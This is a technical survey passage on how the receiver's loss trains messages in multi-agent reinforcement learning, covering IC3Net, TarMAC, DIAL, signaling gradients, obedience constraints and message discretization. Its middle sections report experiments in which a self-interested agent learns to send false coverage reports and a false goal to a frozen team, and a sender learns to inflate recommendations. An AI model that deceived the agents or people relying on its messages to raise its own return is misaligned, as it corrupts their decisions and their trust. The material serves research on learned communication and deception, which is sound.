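On the smaller map, CommNet did worse than agents that couldn't communicate at all. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern in predator-prey, where CommNet agents first gathered at one point and then searched together, which is slower than spreading out. An agent can't tell from an average reward whether its own search contributed anything. IC3Net's lead on the larger map isn't reliable because its results varied a lot, with a spread of 15.2 points there and 17.7 on the smaller map.

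In combat, IC3Net did no better than CommNet. Staying together and concentrating fire is enough to win most battles. Every agent gets the reward for victory, which is large compared with the rewards for individual hits, so the individual rewards resemble a team reward.

Anyone who reruns these experiments should check the settings against the published tables. The appendix of *IC3Net* gives 5, 10 and 20 predators for the three grids, but the results tables and the README use 3, 5 and 10. For the medium traffic junction, the README lowers the arrival rate of cars from 0.05 to 0.02 during training, while Singh and colleagues raise it to 0.2, which makes the task much harder. The README's commands set mean_ratio to 0 for the individual-reward agents without messages and omit it for those with an average reward. They also omit it for IC3Net, so it is worth confirming that the ic3net option switches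 to individual rewards by itself.

### TarMAC with a gate

Das and colleagues acknowledge that TarMAC's attention is a poor fit for competitive tasks. The attention weights are never exactly zero, so some of the sender's state always reaches its rivals.

Das and colleagues therefore combined TarMAC with IC3Net. Each agent first uses IC3Net's gate to decide whether to send a message, and the receivers then apply attention to the sent messages instead of averaging them. They kept the rest of IC3Net's architecture and training, so the receiver's own return still trains the message, now scaled by both the gate and the attention weight. They tested the combination on predator-prey in the mixed setting, and the table gives the average number of steps to finish.

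| System | 3 predators, 5 × 5 | 5 predators, 10 × 10 | 10 predators, 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| IC3Net + TarMAC, one round | 8.31 | 12.74 | 41.67 |
| IC3Net + TarMAC, two rounds | 7.24 | not reported | 35.57 |

The one-round comparison isolates the effect of attention better than most in this literature because it changed only how receivers combine messages. On the largest grid, attention saved about 11 steps, and a second round saved another six. The benefit of the second round is less certain, because the averages come from only three training runs and the spreads on that grid are 5.82 and 3.96 steps.

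Das and colleagues present the combination as an extension to mixed and competitive tasks, but report results only for the mixed one. They mention that the prey has a reason to hide its location, but give no data on whether it did. They also didn't test TarMAC without the gate under individual rewards, so the harm from the leak is argued but not measured.

### Tests with opponents and dilemmas

Few experiments involve real conflicts of interest. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists only IC3Net as tested on competitive tasks, and only a handful of systems, including TarMAC, as tested with self-interested agents. The most direct later test of DIAL with a sender and receiver whose interests conflict is the recommendation game of Lin and colleagues, in which the sender learned to be honest and gave up possible gains from lying.

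*Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of DIAL with two competing teams. Two predators chase two prey, and each predator has one target that only its teammate knows. Each predator sends its teammate a single number, and the teammate's prediction error trains the small network that produced it. The paper replaced DIAL's noise unit with a simpler activation function that worked better, so the messages stay continuous during execution. In one version, the prey can overhear the messages.

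| Setting | Average reward | Best reward in a run, averaged over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predators see their own targets | −50.93 | −18.6 |
| No messages | −119.81 | −43.6 |
| Private messages | −64.49 | −17.6 |
| Messages the prey can overhear | −129.20 | −24.0 |

With private messages, the predators did nearly as well as predators that could see their own targets. When the prey could listen, the predators' average reward fell to about what it was without messages, although their best results were still much better than that. The averages in these two settings each have a spread of around 70 points, so they don't show which setting is worse.

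In both versions, the predators learned a working code for the targets, so the loss came from the prey using what they overheard. DIAL did not directly train the predators to make the code harder for the prey to read, since only a teammate's error trained the code. Vanneste and colleagues suggest encryption as future work.

Gradients in this design pass only between teammates, who share a goal, so the experiment tests rivalry between predators and prey, not between agents that exchange gradients. A reimplementation of the public channel needs to give the prey a copy of the predators' messages behind a stop-gradient. Otherwise, if the program backpropagates every loss, the prey's loss will train the predators to reveal their targets more clearly.

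Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents with a direct incentive to hurt one another. Their system, DGN, gives all agents the same weights but rewards each one individually. Each agent encodes its observation, then uses two layers of attention to combine its encoding with those of its three nearest neighbours. The agent computes its Q-values from the result, and the only reward in their targets is its own. The loss is the sum of all agents' squared TD errors. As in DIAL, an agent's error therefore trains the encoders of other agents whose information it used.

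In the game, called jungle, 20 agents share a field with 12 sources of food. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating, 2 for attacking another agent, and -4 for being attacked. An attack therefore earns the attacker twice as much as eating, but it lowers the agents' combined reward by 2.

| System | Mean reward | Attacks between agents |
|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| CommNet, trained with Q-learning | 0.30 | 5.44 |
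| Independent agents with shared weights | 0.24 | 7.35 |

Jiang and colleagues argue that DGN promotes mutual help because training considers an agent's neighbours together, but the loss function supports a narrower claim. A victim's error can change the message the attacker's encoder sends to the victim, but the attacker's target for an attack contains the full 2 points and none of what the victim loses. If DGN agents attack less, the more likely reason is that they can better predict how a fight will turn out for themselves, or find food without one.

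The comparison with CommNet also suggests that the cross-agent gradient isn't sufficient. CommNet passes gradients through its messages too, but its agents attacked almost five times as often as DGN's. DGN also uses attention, limits communication to neighbours and adds a loss term that keeps attention stable over time, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient caused the remaining improvement.

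*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learn how much of their reward to share with their neighbours. In jungle, they did better than all the other methods tested, including DGN and another message-passing system. Reward sharing can make an attacker bear part of its victim's loss, an effect that rule (b) leaves out.

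## Training a sender on its own return

Under rule (b), the receiver's return trains what a message contains, so a sender can't learn to use its messages for its own gain. The prey in IC3Net, for example, could only close its gate. Training the content on the sender's own return requires rule (d), in which that return multiplies the log-probability of the receiver's action and the update leaves the receiver's weights unchanged. The program also has to stop the gradient of the receiver's own loss at the message, since otherwise both returns train the content, as under rule (c), and it has to be able to differentiate the receiver's network, or at least a model of it.

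None of this gives the receiver an incentive to rely on the messages. In the worked game, a receiver that kept learning ended up ignoring a sender that trained on its own return. Blumenkamp and Prorok avoided this by freezing the receivers after they had learned to rely on one another's messages. Lin and colleagues let the receiver learn and constrained the sender instead.

### The cooperative and the self-interested gradient

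Blumenkamp and Prorok gave agents individual rewards and a common differentiable channel. Each agent encodes the part of a grid it can see into a list of numbers, its first message. A graph neural network combines the messages of agents within range and relays them over several hops, and a final network outputs the action probabilities. All team members share one set of weights θ.

Let A_i be agent i's estimated advantage, computed from its own rewards. In the lemma for a cooperative team, agent i contributes the gradient

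g_i = E[ A_i · Σ_j ∂log π(a_j)/∂θ ]

The sum covers every agent's action, including agent i's. Adding up the contributions of the whole team gives

Σ_i g_i = E[ (Σ_i A_i) · Σ_j ∂log π(a_j)/∂θ ]

The summed log-probabilities are the log-probability of the joint action, and the summed advantages are the advantage for the total reward. The team is therefore equivalent to a single agent with a single reward, and the update is rule (c) with a critic. An older theorem on actor-critic methods guarantees that training converges to a local maximum of the total return if the policies are differentiable, the updates are slow enough and the critic has a form compatible with the policy.

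The other lemma covers a self-interested agent n that has its own weights θ_n, while everyone else's weights stay fixed:

g_n = E[ A_n · Σ_j ∂log π(a_j)/∂θ_n ]

The proof is the same, with agent n's reward in place of the total, and gives rule (d). The agent's own action trains its movements in the usual way, and gradients from the other agents' actions reach θ_n only through the messages that agent n sent them. The two lemmas differ only in which weights change and in the number that multiplies the gradient.

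The published lemmas write the advantage as a function of the state alone. If the advantage were the same for every action the agents might sample, both gradients would average to zero. An implementation therefore needs an estimate that depends on what the agents did, as the paper's estimator does. The experiments use a variant of PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, so the convergence proof doesn't strictly cover them.

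### One self-interested agent in a trained team

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent, for 2 to 7.5 times as many steps as the team had needed. Finally, they let the team continue training with the self-interested agent present.

They used three tasks:

- **Coverage.** Six agents explore a 24 × 24 grid in which 40% of the cells are obstacles. An agent earns 1 for entering a cell that nobody has entered before.
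- **Split coverage.** The same number of agents start in the left half of a grid and earn rewards only for new cells in the right half, which they reach through a single gap.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen agents share a 12 × 12 warehouse. Each earns 1 for every step that it spends at its own goal, for at most 50 steps, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. Agents don't see one another's positions, so they have to communicate them.

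The table gives the average return per agent. In the "silent" column, the self-interested agent could not send messages to the others.

| Task | Agents | Team before replacement | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sending | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Self-interested | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
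| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning | Self-interested | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Sending messages more than doubled the self-interested agent's return in every task, with gains of 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Messages had helped the team much less. Without them, the team still averaged 63.2 in coverage, about four points less than with them, a difference within the spread between episodes.

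The drop in coverage from 67.1 to 45.6 overstates the harm from the messages. Six agents with 67.1 each would have entered 403 cells, but the grid has only about 346 free ones, so the 67.1 is probably a total divided by five. Part of the drop would then come from sharing the grid with one more agent. In the fairer comparison, with the silent agent, the team's coverage fell from 58.6 to 45.6.

In the coverage tasks, the messages mostly moved reward between the team and the self-interested agent. The five team members and the self-interested agent earned 339 points in total when it was silent and 332 when it sent messages. In path planning, the total fell from 438 to 171. The self-interested agent gained 20 points and its fifteen teammates lost about 287, but rule (d) contains no term for the teammates' losses.

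### What the messages contained

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, the interpreter, to reconstruct a team member's observations from its messages. They then applied the interpreter to the self-interested agent's messages. It decoded the team's messages to the areas the agents had actually covered, and the self-interested agent's messages to false ones. In path planning, the self-interested agent reported a false goal.

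This finding is less conclusive than it looks, because a network trained on the team's code would misread even accurate information in a different code. In a second test, which deals with this problem, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter on what the graph network produced inside each receiver. They found that the receivers' representation of the covered area became wrong when the self-interested agent sent messages. The frozen team read the messages in its old code, so false reports in that code misled it.

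The builders only removed the other agents' rewards from the agent's update; they didn't program it to deceive. When the interests didn't conflict, the same update produced no deception. In a further experiment, a wall split the grid in half, with the self-interested agent alone on one side and the team on the other. Messages could still cross. The agent learned to cover its own half, the team's coverage stayed the same, and it made no difference whether the agent could send messages. The derivation in "Working out whose return trains a message" predicts this, because the receivers' actions couldn't affect the sender's return.

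Retraining undid the manipulation. The team recovered most of its earlier return in all three tasks, and the self-interested agent earned less than it had when it sent no messages. The same would happen in the worked game if a builder trained both agents under rule (b), froze the trusting receiver, switched the sender to rule (d), and later let the receiver learn again.

The large gains therefore measure what a sender can do to receivers that have stopped learning. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at the same time, and studying the resulting equilibria, to future work.

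### The signaling gradient

Lin and colleagues studied the case in which both the sender and the receiver learn. They consider DIAL the closest earlier method to theirs, but object that its sender is altruistic by design, which suits full cooperation and may not suit agents with different interests. For such agents they define the Markov signaling game. At each step, the sender sees the full state s and sends a message m. The receiver sees only part of the state, o, and chooses an action a based on o and m. The state and the action determine both agents' rewards and the next state. The message does not directly affect the rewards or the next state, and the sender takes no other action, so it can raise its return only by changing what the receiver does.

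The sender samples m with probability p(m | s, o). Let Q_i(s, a) be the return the sender can expect after the receiver takes action a in state s. The signaling gradient changes the sender's weights in proportion to

E[ Q_i(s, a) · ( ∇log π(a | o, m) + ∇log p(m | s, o) ) ]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the sender's weights. The part with π is rule (d)'s path through the receiver, and the part with p is rule (a)'s. The ordinary policy gradient for a sampled message has only the second part:

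E[ Q_i(s, m) · ∇log p(m | s, o) ]

Here Q_i(s, m) is the sender's expected return after sending m. Lin and colleagues call this gradient biased, and repeat the claim in a post on their project page and in the *IDMARL slides* (2024).

### Testing the claim of bias

As the comparison of the update rules showed, the ordinary gradient is unbiased for a sampled message and a receiver with fixed weights. The extra term comes from the way Lin and colleagues differentiate the sender's expected return, which in a one-step game is

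V = Σ_m p(m | s, o) · Σ_a π(a | o, m) · Q_i(s, a)

Each term of the outer sum stands for one particular message. The probability that the receiver takes action a after that message depends only on the receiver's weights, so its derivative with respect to the sender's weights is zero. Applying the product rule to p and π therefore leaves only one nonzero term. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling operation as zero.

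A small calculation confirms that the ordinary policy gradient needs no extra term. Suppose a receiver plays a = 1 with probability 0.8 after receiving a 1 and 0.3 after receiving a 0. The sender earns 2 whenever the receiver plays 1, and it sends a 1 with probability p. Its expected return is 2 · [0.8p + 0.3(1 − p)] = 0.6 + p, whose slope in p is 1. The ordinary policy gradient has the same value on average, since p · 1.6 · (1/p) − (1 − p) · 0.6 · 1/(1 − p) = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.

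The extra term does matter for other kinds of message.

| How the sender makes the message | Receiver term, with ∇log π | Correct gradient |
|---|---|---|
| It draws a symbol | zero | the message term alone |
| It adds random noise to a computed number | not zero | either term alone |
| It computes a number without noise | not zero | the receiver term alone |

When the sender adds noise, the two terms estimate the same effect in different ways, so using both counts it twice. In the worked game with noisy messages, each term alone gives an average of (+0.25, +0.17) for the messages in states 0 and 1, and both together give (+0.50, +0.33). The gradient doubles if the program holds the drawn message constant when it differentiates log p. If the program also differentiates through the draw, the derivative of log p cancels to zero for noise of a fixed size, and the total is correct.

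Lin and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax approximation to keep a gradient for their sampled messages. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes this approximation as a biased estimator. The extra term, which was meant to remove a bias, can therefore introduce one. In the example with slope 1, suppose p is 0.5, the receiver's probabilities come from a logistic function, and a cruder approximation backpropagates through the sampled bit as if it were p. The receiver term then adds 0.83, so the total is 1.83.

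A receiver that learns changes the sender's situation from one update to the next. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen but incorrect when every agent is changing at once. The signaling gradient, however, differentiates through the receiver's current policy, not its next update. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues split the receiver's derivative into a part that passes through the message and a part that passes through the receiver's weights as they learn. They left the effect of the second part for future work.

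The experiments don't support the claim of bias either. In the recommendation game, the signaling gradient and the ordinary policy gradient reached the same result. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of links between successive states, but their extra term would also appear in a single-step game.

The signaling gradient did help in their second game, Reaching Goals. A receiver moves around a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 grid that always contains a red and a green apple. The receiver earns a reward for the green apple and the sender earns one for the red apple, but only the sender can see where the apples are. Each agent is also penalized at every step for the receiver's distance from that agent's apple. The message is a small image with one entry for each cell. The score-function estimate becomes noisier as a message gets longer, so the path through the receiver plausibly helped by providing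 a clearer signal about which entries to change. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more for itself.

### When the sender can't differentiate the receiver

Lin and colleagues defend differentiating through an opponent's network, though it may seem odd for a self-interested agent to do so. They describe it as ordinary centralised training, in which the sender practises with the receiver and no longer needs it once trained.

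*The Reciprocity Gradient* removes the need for access to the other agents' policies. In the paper's game, a donor gives a recipient any amount from nothing to a full donation. The recipient gains more than the donor gives up, then publishes a rating that adds to the donor's reputation. Each agent bases its donation on the recipient's reputation, so an agent's donations and ratings can both affect its later rewards through several other agents. The learner fits private models of the others' policies to public observations and backpropagates its own return through those models. Because actions, ratings and rewards are all continuous, the method can differentiate the return directly, without a score-function term.

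The learner reached 99% of the return under full cooperation, the same as a version with direct access to the others' policies. Four other learning methods, none of which differentiated through the other agents, ended up with constant outputs in settings where an agent had to respond to context. The population followed fixed social norms throughout, so the receivers in this result don't adapt either.

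### Obedience constraints

The obedience constraints are what made the difference in the recommendation game. The idea comes from information design, a branch of economics. According to *Sequential Information Design* (2022), the sender commits to a signaling scheme, that is, a probability of each message in each state, before the state is known. The receiver knows the scheme, works out what each message implies about the state, and picks the action with the highest expected return. If messages are recommendations, a recommendation is persuasive when the recommended action is the receiver's best choice given that it was recommended. For each recommended action a and each alternative a′, this requires

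Σ_s P(s) · p(a | s) · [ R_j(s, a) − R_j(s, a′) ] ≥ 0

where P(s) is the probability of the state and R_j the receiver's reward. The sender's best scheme is the solution to a linear program with these constraints.

Lin and colleagues found this form unsuited to learning. With only as many messages as actions, the receiver either follows every recommendation or ignores them all, and a few bad ones early in training can be enough to make it ignore them permanently. They extended the constraint to messages that describe the state. The extended constraint requires that the receiver do at least as well by responding to the message it got as by responding as if it had got a different one. The training program adds a penalty, weighted by a fixed factor λ, to the sender's objective whenever an estimate of the constraint falls below zero. The estimate requires a critic for the receiver's return, so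 the sender's training depends on the receiver's rewards even though the sender was supposed to pursue only its own.

In the recommendation game, a professor who recommends every strong student and just under half of the weak ones earns almost 2/3 per student, twice as much as with honest letters. The employer then earns almost nothing. With the constraints, both the ordinary policy gradient and the signaling gradient reached this outcome. The professor trained with DIAL was honest and earned less, but Lin and colleagues judge methods mainly by the sender's return, which DIAL isn't designed to increase.

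The experiments used a discount factor of 0.1, and values up to 0.8 were later found to work too. A low discount factor matters because a receiver that cares about the future, here the employer, could refuse to hire anyone for a while, even on persuasive recommendations, to force the professor to be more honest.

### The worked game with commitment

In the worked game, s = 1 has probability 0.4, the receiver earns 1 for matching the state, and the sender earns 2 whenever the receiver plays a = 1. Suppose the sender can commit to recommending a = 1 whenever s = 1 and in a fraction x of the cases where s = 0. Otherwise it recommends a = 0, so a receiver that gets this recommendation knows that s = 0.

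The advice to play 1 is right in 0.4 of all cases and wrong in 0.6x of them, so the receiver follows it as long as 0.4 ≥ 0.6x, that is, up to x = 2/3. At x = 2/3, the sender recommends a = 1 in 0.4 + 0.4 = 80% of all cases and earns 1.6. The receiver is right in all the s = 1 cases and a third of the s = 0 cases, so it earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the same as it would earn with no messages. The sender can't do better, because the receiver follows the advice to play 1 only if it is right at least as often as it is wrong, and it can be right in at most 40% of all cases.

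The scheme fails without commitment. If the receiver follows the advice, the sender's return is 2 · (0.4 + 0.6x), which increases with x. Rule (d) therefore raises x past 2/3, and the receiver then stops following it.

A penalty like the one Lin and colleagues use can do the work of a commitment. The constraint for a recommendation to play 1 is 0.4 − 0.6x ≥ 0, so the sender's objective becomes

2 · (0.4 + 0.6x) + λ · min(0, 0.4 − 0.6x)

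The slope is 1.2 below x = 2/3 and 1.2 − 0.6λ above it. Training settles at 2/3 if λ is more than 2, but if λ is less than 2, x rises to 1 and the receiver stops acting on the messages. A program that counts the sender's return twice, as can happen with the signaling gradient, needs λ to be above 4. At exactly 2/3 the receiver gains nothing by obeying, so a builder would want to require 0.4 − 0.6x ≥ ε for some margin ε. The sender then earns 1.6 − 2ε and the receiver 0.6 + ε, and at ε = 0.4 the sender is completely honest. In the recommendation game, Lin and colleagues also found that the sender became more honest as they raised λ or the margin, until honesty levelled off.

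Lin and colleagues say that learning makes the commitment assumption unnecessary, because repeated interaction in training lets a sender build credibility. But in their own comparison, repeated interaction without the constraints led to an employer that hired nobody, which suggests otherwise. In the worked game, the builder's choice of λ replaces the sender's commitment.

| How the sender trains | Share of s = 0 cases in which it recommends a = 1 | Sender | Receiver |
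|---|---|---|---|
| On the receiver's return, rule (b) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| On its own return, with λ above 2 | 2/3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| On its own return, with a frozen receiver that trusts it | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| On its own return, with a receiver that keeps learning | messages carry no information | 0 | 0.6 |

The rewards are the same in every row, so how honest the sender becomes depends on the update rule and on whether the receiver is still learning. Honest messages from a trained system are no evidence that the sender's interests match the receiver's, and they don't show that the sender will stay honest if someone trains it further. Training a sender on its own return with the receivers frozen would raise that return most when the receivers believe its messages, as they do after it has learned honesty under rule (b).

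## Bits, tokens and hidden states: which messages let the gradient through

The receiver's loss can train a message only if the training program can differentiate through it. The form a message takes after training doesn't show whether the receiver's loss trained it, so you have to check the training program to find out. RIAL and DIAL agents both send bits during execution, but only DIAL's senders learned from the receiver's error. Agents can also exchange long lists of real numbers without any training at all.

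### Getting a derivative past the rounding step

Let x be the number that the sender's network outputs and H(x) the bit it sends, which is 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise. The derivative of H is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it doesn't exist. So automatic differentiation returns a gradient of zero at this step, usually without an error message. The receiver still learns to read the bits, but the gradient of its loss doesn't reach the sender through them.

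*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compares five ways around this problem, all within DIAL. In the table, σ is the logistic function, n is normally distributed noise, g is noise from a logistic distribution, and τ is a setting called the temperature.

| Method | What the receiver reads in training | What the program differentiates | What the receiver reads at execution |
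|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unit (from the original DIAL) | σ(x + n) | σ(x + n) | H(x) |
| Straight-through estimator | H(x) | x | H(x) |
| Gumbel-softmax | σ((x + g)/τ) | σ((x + g)/τ) | H(x + g) |
| Straight-through noise unit | H(x + n) | σ(x + n) | H(x) |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | H(x + g) | σ((x + g)/τ) | H(x + g) |

The noise unit and the Gumbel-softmax give the receiver real numbers during training, so the path has a derivative. The three straight-through methods give the receiver bits even during training and use the derivative of a smoother function on the backward pass.

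The published formula for the Gumbel-softmax is a softmax over the log-probabilities of the two bit values, each with its own draw of Gumbel noise added. For a single bit it reduces to the expression above, because log σ(x) − log(1 − σ(x)) = x and the difference between two Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution. The logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so with τ = 1 the Gumbel-softmax is nearly the same in training as DIAL's noise unit with σ = 1.8. They differ at execution, where the noise unit rounds x, while the Gumbel-softmax adds fresh noise first and so sends a 1 with probability σ(x).

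### What the bias does

With the noise unit and the Gumbel-softmax, the gradient is exact for the real-valued messages used in training, but not for the bits that agents send after training. Straight-through gradients are biased even in training, because the program differentiates a different function from the one it ran.

For example, suppose the receiver's loss is (m − 0.4)², where m is the number it reads, and x is a weight that training adjusts directly. The loss is 0.16 for a message of 0 and 0.36 for a message of 1, so the sender should always send 0. But the loss is lowest at 0.4, which a single bit can't express, and all five gradients move the message towards 0.4. The score-function gradient uses only the losses at 0 and 1.

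| Method | Where x ends up | How often the sender then sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise unit, with or without straight-through | below 0 | never |
| Straight-through estimator | jumps back and forth across 0 | 1 or 0, depending on when training stops |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | about −1.0 | 26% |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | about −0.55 | 37% |
| Score function | keeps falling | almost never |

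With the straight-through estimator, x never settles. The gradient lowers x when it is positive (the receiver reads 1) and raises x when it is negative (the receiver reads 0). The noise unit gets the right answer because the bit nearest to 0.4 also gives the lower loss, which isn't true of every loss function.

A trained receiver is a complicated function, and if its training messages were all 0 or 1, it can have almost any slope at those two points. A straight-through gradient can therefore point in the wrong direction.

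### What the comparisons found

In 2022, Vanneste and colleagues found no discretization method that was best in every environment. The straight-through estimator and the Gumbel-softmax did well in some and failed completely in others. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, by the same group, added harder tasks, with five training runs for each method and a team reward throughout.

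In their matrix game, each agent receives a number, and half the time all the numbers are the same. Every agent sends one message and then says whether the numbers match. The reward is the number of correct answers, so guessing earns half the maximum. In the speaker–listener game, the speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target, and the listener has to go there. The reward falls as the listener's distance from the target grows, so scores closer to zero are better.

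| Task | Noise unit | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through noise unit | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, 3 agents, 4 numbers (maximum 3) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Matrix, 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Matrix, 10 agents, 2 numbers, damaged messages (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
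| Speaker–listener, Q-learning | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker–listener, with a central critic | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |

With 256 numbers, the straight-through estimator came close to its final score after about 5,000 training iterations. The other methods started improving only after about 15,000 and needed more than 60,000 to reach their best. The noise explains the delay, because it determines which bit the receiver gets while x is small, so the network first has to learn to produce larger outputs. The average size of x stayed below 0.5 with the straight-through estimator but rose to about 1.8 with the noise unit and the Gumbel-softmax.

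The same noise helped when the channel was unreliable. In the third task, the program had a 50% chance of flipping a random bit of the message, so agents needed three bits to send one bit of information reliably. Four methods learned such a code. With the straight-through estimator, the agents sent the same message for both numbers and did no better than guessing. The group hypothesizes that noise lets the sender explore other codes, while the straight-through estimator provides no exploration of its own.

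The Gumbel-softmax methods still draw random noise at execution, so a trained sender sometimes sends the wrong bit. The group blames this for the methods' slightly lower scores in several tasks.

They recommend the straight-through noise unit as the only method that never failed. But with Q-learning it scored −30.0, close to the worst in that row, with a spread of 9.4 between runs. The stronger evidence for it comes from a task in which one speaker guides several listeners at once, where it and the plain Gumbel-softmax did clearly better than the other methods. The others' average scores were not much above the −30 or so that agents can reach without communicating.

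### The score function and misleading signs in the code

*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* summarises a 2017 game by Havrylov and Titov in which a sender describes an image in a sequence of words and a receiver picks the image out of a set. Havrylov and Titov trained the sender either with REINFORCE, whose score-function gradient needs no substitute derivative, or with the receiver's gradient through a straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which uses one. The sender's words were discrete in both cases. The receiver learned from the squared error of its prediction, so its loss involved no environment rewards.

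A program can use a Gumbel-softmax or a straight-through estimator without passing gradients between agents. MADDPG, a method in which a critic scores the agents' actions, uses the Gumbel-softmax for discrete messages, but the gradient that corrects a message comes from the return the critic predicts. In a 2021 system by Lin, Huh and others, the sender compresses its observation into a message with a straight-through estimator. It learns only from how well a decoder can reconstruct that observation, not from any other agent's loss.

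### Rounding with shared noise

Freed and co-authors developed a method in 2020 that removes the bias. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, explain and extend it. The sender and receiver run synchronised random number generators, so both know the same noise ε, which is uniform between −δ/2 and δ/2. Here δ is the width of one rounding step. The agents then do the following:

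1. The sender computes a number z between 0 and 1 and adds ε.
2. It works out which step the sum falls into and sends the number of that step, m, as a discrete message.
3. The receiver takes the middle of the step, δ(m + 1/2), and subtracts ε.

Suppose δ = 0.25 and z = 0.40. If ε = 0.05, the sum is 0.45, which lies in step 1 (from 0.25 to 0.50). The receiver subtracts ε from the middle of that step, 0.375, and gets 0.325. If ε = −0.10, the sum is 0.30, also in step 1, and the receiver gets 0.475. Over many draws, the receiver's error is spread evenly between −0.125 and 0.125, whatever z is. The procedure is therefore equivalent to adding random noise to z that doesn't depend on the sender's weights, so the derivative of the receiver's number with respect to z is exactly 1.

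The straight-through estimator also uses a derivative of 1, but here the shared noise makes that value correct. The agents round in the same way during execution, so the gradient is also unbiased for the messages they will send then. In the earlier example, a sender with δ = 0.5 could set z = 0.4 and send one bit per message. The receiver would read 0.4 on average, and the expected loss would be 0.02, compared with 0.16 for always sending 0.

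The 2020 version worked only for values of z between 0 and 1. Kapoor and colleagues allow any real number and penalize the length of each number in the message by log₂(2|z|/δ + 1), an upper bound on its expected number of bits. The sender learns both from the receiver's loss, through z, and from this penalty, which pushes it to use fewer bits.

They tested the penalty in a small grid world where a speaker tells a listener which of six places is the goal. The speaker learned to use an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, which came up 51.5% of the time, and about 16 bits for the rarest, which came up 0.3% of the time. Its messages averaged 4.75 bits overall, fewer than the 6 bits a fixed-length code would need for the grid's 64 cells, but well above the theoretical minimum of 1.81 bits.

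Kapoor and colleagues then added the method to IC3Net, TarMAC and two other systems and compared it with straight-through rounding to a fixed number of bits. In the hard predator-prey task, it raised the success rate of two of the systems by over 155% and 75% over the straight-through versions. In a few cases, such as TarMAC at the hard traffic junction, straight-through rounding was competitive. Each system had five runs, and many of the confidence intervals are wide. All agents shared one reward, even in IC3Net, which was designed for individual rewards, so these results don't show how the method affects agents with different interests. The method also needs synchronised noise, and Kapoor and colleagues left the effect of losing synchronisation to future work.

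### Language models that exchange text

Most agents built on large language models send one another text. The sender's network turns its last hidden state into a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and samples one. The receiver looks up that token's embedding, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the probability the sender gave the token. As with any sampled message, the gradient of the receiver's loss can't reach the sender's probabilities unless the builder adds one of the approximations above.

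A text message can still let the gradient through if the receiver reuses the sender's KV cache. This cache holds the keys and values a language model stores for each token it has read or written, so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones without recomputing them. Some systems save time by letting the receiver reuse the sender's cache instead of reading the text again. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication through internal states, describes one called RelayCaching, which reuses more than 80% of the cache, but only at inference. If a system also reused the cache in training and backpropagated the receiver's loss through it, the gradient would reach the sender's computations even though the agents appear to exchange only words.

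### Language models that exchange hidden states

Agents can also pass embeddings, hidden states or caches instead of text. These are continuous, so the receiver's loss can in principle be differentiated with respect to the sender's weights. The loss trains the sender only if the system is being trained at all, the backward pass includes the sender's computation, and the optimiser is allowed to change the sender's weights.

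Liu reviewed 18 works available by 15 July 2026 and lists 13 of them as training-free. One is LatentMAS, which *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds from unmodified language models. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input for up to 80 steps, then passes its KV cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. Zou and colleagues use a matrix to keep the hidden states close to ordinary inputs, and they calculate it directly from the model's embedding tables instead of training it. They report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than with text or a single model, and 71–84% fewer output tokens. They call LatentMAS "end-to-end", which refers to how the agents work together when they run. It has no training loss, so no gradient passes between the agents.

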